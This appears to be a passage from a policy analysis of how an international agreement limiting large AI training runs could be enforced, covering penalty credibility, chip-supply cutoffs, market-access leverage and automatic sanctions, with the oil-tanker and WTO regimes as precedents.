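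The regulation of oil tankers shows how better detection and credible penalties can work together. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Detection and punishment improved at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

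Sanctions may not deter states from joining an agreement. Across more than 200 environmental treaties, specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. An AI agreement may be different, because giving access to sites and losing chips would burden its members much more.

### Rivals with a stake

Hathaway argues that states do not retaliate over human rights abuses elsewhere because the abuses do them little harm. This reason would not apply to a prohibited AI training run, which rivals would have a strong motive to find and stop.

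The same rivalry makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from a secret training run, would keep the gain even if others found out, and has a 50% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed 20 points to deter it. If a race with a rival doubles the value of the run to 20 points, the penalty must exceed 40. Rivals will also watch more closely, and if that raises the chance of detection to 80%, the penalty only has to exceed 25. In this example, the closer watch offsets most of the extra temptation. Nobody knows the real numbers, and with different ones the closer watch could more than offset it.

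Retaliation in kind is a poor penalty for many AI violations. A country can answer a forbidden tariff with a tariff of its own and lift it later. If it answers a forbidden training run with another, it may regain its position, but there are then two dangerous models instead of one, and probably neither side still observes the limit. A government that takes the danger seriously might prefer to tolerate the first violation, and a rival that predicts this could cheat.

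A separate penalty is therefore more credible. Suppose the violation does 10 points of harm to the other government, and cutting off trade in chips does that government 3 points of harm through lost sales. The cutoff is worthwhile if it has more than a 30% chance of making the violator stop and undo the damage.

A prohibited training run may be impossible to undo, since the violator can hide a copy of the trained model. The tariff model assumes that cheating brings a temporary gain and that the violator will want cooperation later. If one large training run gave a state a lasting lead, the threat of losing future benefits might not deter it. The argument from mutual interest is therefore strongest for violations that build up slowly, such as adding undeclared chips, because other states can respond before the violator has gained much.

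### Penalties under an AI agreement

Expulsion, one of the sanctions counted in the 2022 meta-analysis, would often be self-defeating because it would free the violator from its obligations and remove the inspectors. It makes sense only if membership brings benefits that the violator can't get elsewhere.

Access to chips could be one such benefit. Because the supply chain is concentrated, a small group of governments could stop deliveries. But a cutoff would not affect chips a country already has. A state with 500,000 chips as fast as an H100 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The threat would better deter a programme that needs new chips every year, and suppliers could strengthen the threat by delivering in small instalments, each conditional on a clean inspection.

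Pressure would also work much better against some states than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Together, the two could put great pressure on a third country that broke the rules, but they would find it harder to put pressure on each other. China has its own chipmaker in Huawei. The United States designs most of the leading chips, though it depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could in principle threaten to withhold these supplies, but Taiwan is very unlikely to do so because it relies on the United States for its defence.

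Market access offers broader leverage. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would refuse to import goods made using uncertified countries' AI and refuse to export chips to those countries. This resembles a hard clause in a trade agreement. The human rights record suggests that members would enforce it against small economies but hesitate to enforce it against large ones. A country that would lose 2% of its trade by punishing China might look for reasons to find the evidence inconclusive.

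The parties could reduce that temptation by setting the penalty in advance and making it automatic, as the WTO does, so that a government needs support to block a sanction instead of to impose one. The WTO's timetable would be far too slow, since a panel can take up to 18 months and a training run may take five weeks. An AI agreement might require chip deliveries to stop within days of a failed inspection or a refusal to admit inspectors, and to resume if a panel later found that the state had complied. A wrongly accused state would lose a few weeks of deliveries, and the others could compensate it.

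Benefits that the parties share would be the easiest to suspend. Some proposals, such as Bilge's draft treaty, include a joint international laboratory, and a member state could lose access to the laboratory's models while it was in violation. The European Community could similarly withhold money from Rwanda because it hadn't yet paid it. However, the benefit has to be worth more than cheating, and a state that could build an equally good model by itself would lose little.

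Scholefield and colleagues' 2025 proposal would act directly on the developer by letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause its work. This could stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, which a trade sanction is unlikely to do. But the network would need the developer's own government to enforce the pause. That would work well if the company had defied its government, but badly if it was carrying out the government's plans.

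The response should also depend on which duty a state has broken. For a late incident report or an unclear safety plan, the parties could start with Chayes and Chayes's remedies and keep sanctions for repeated failures. A hidden data centre is much less likely to have an innocent explanation, and the training run may finish while the parties are still discussing what the rule meant.
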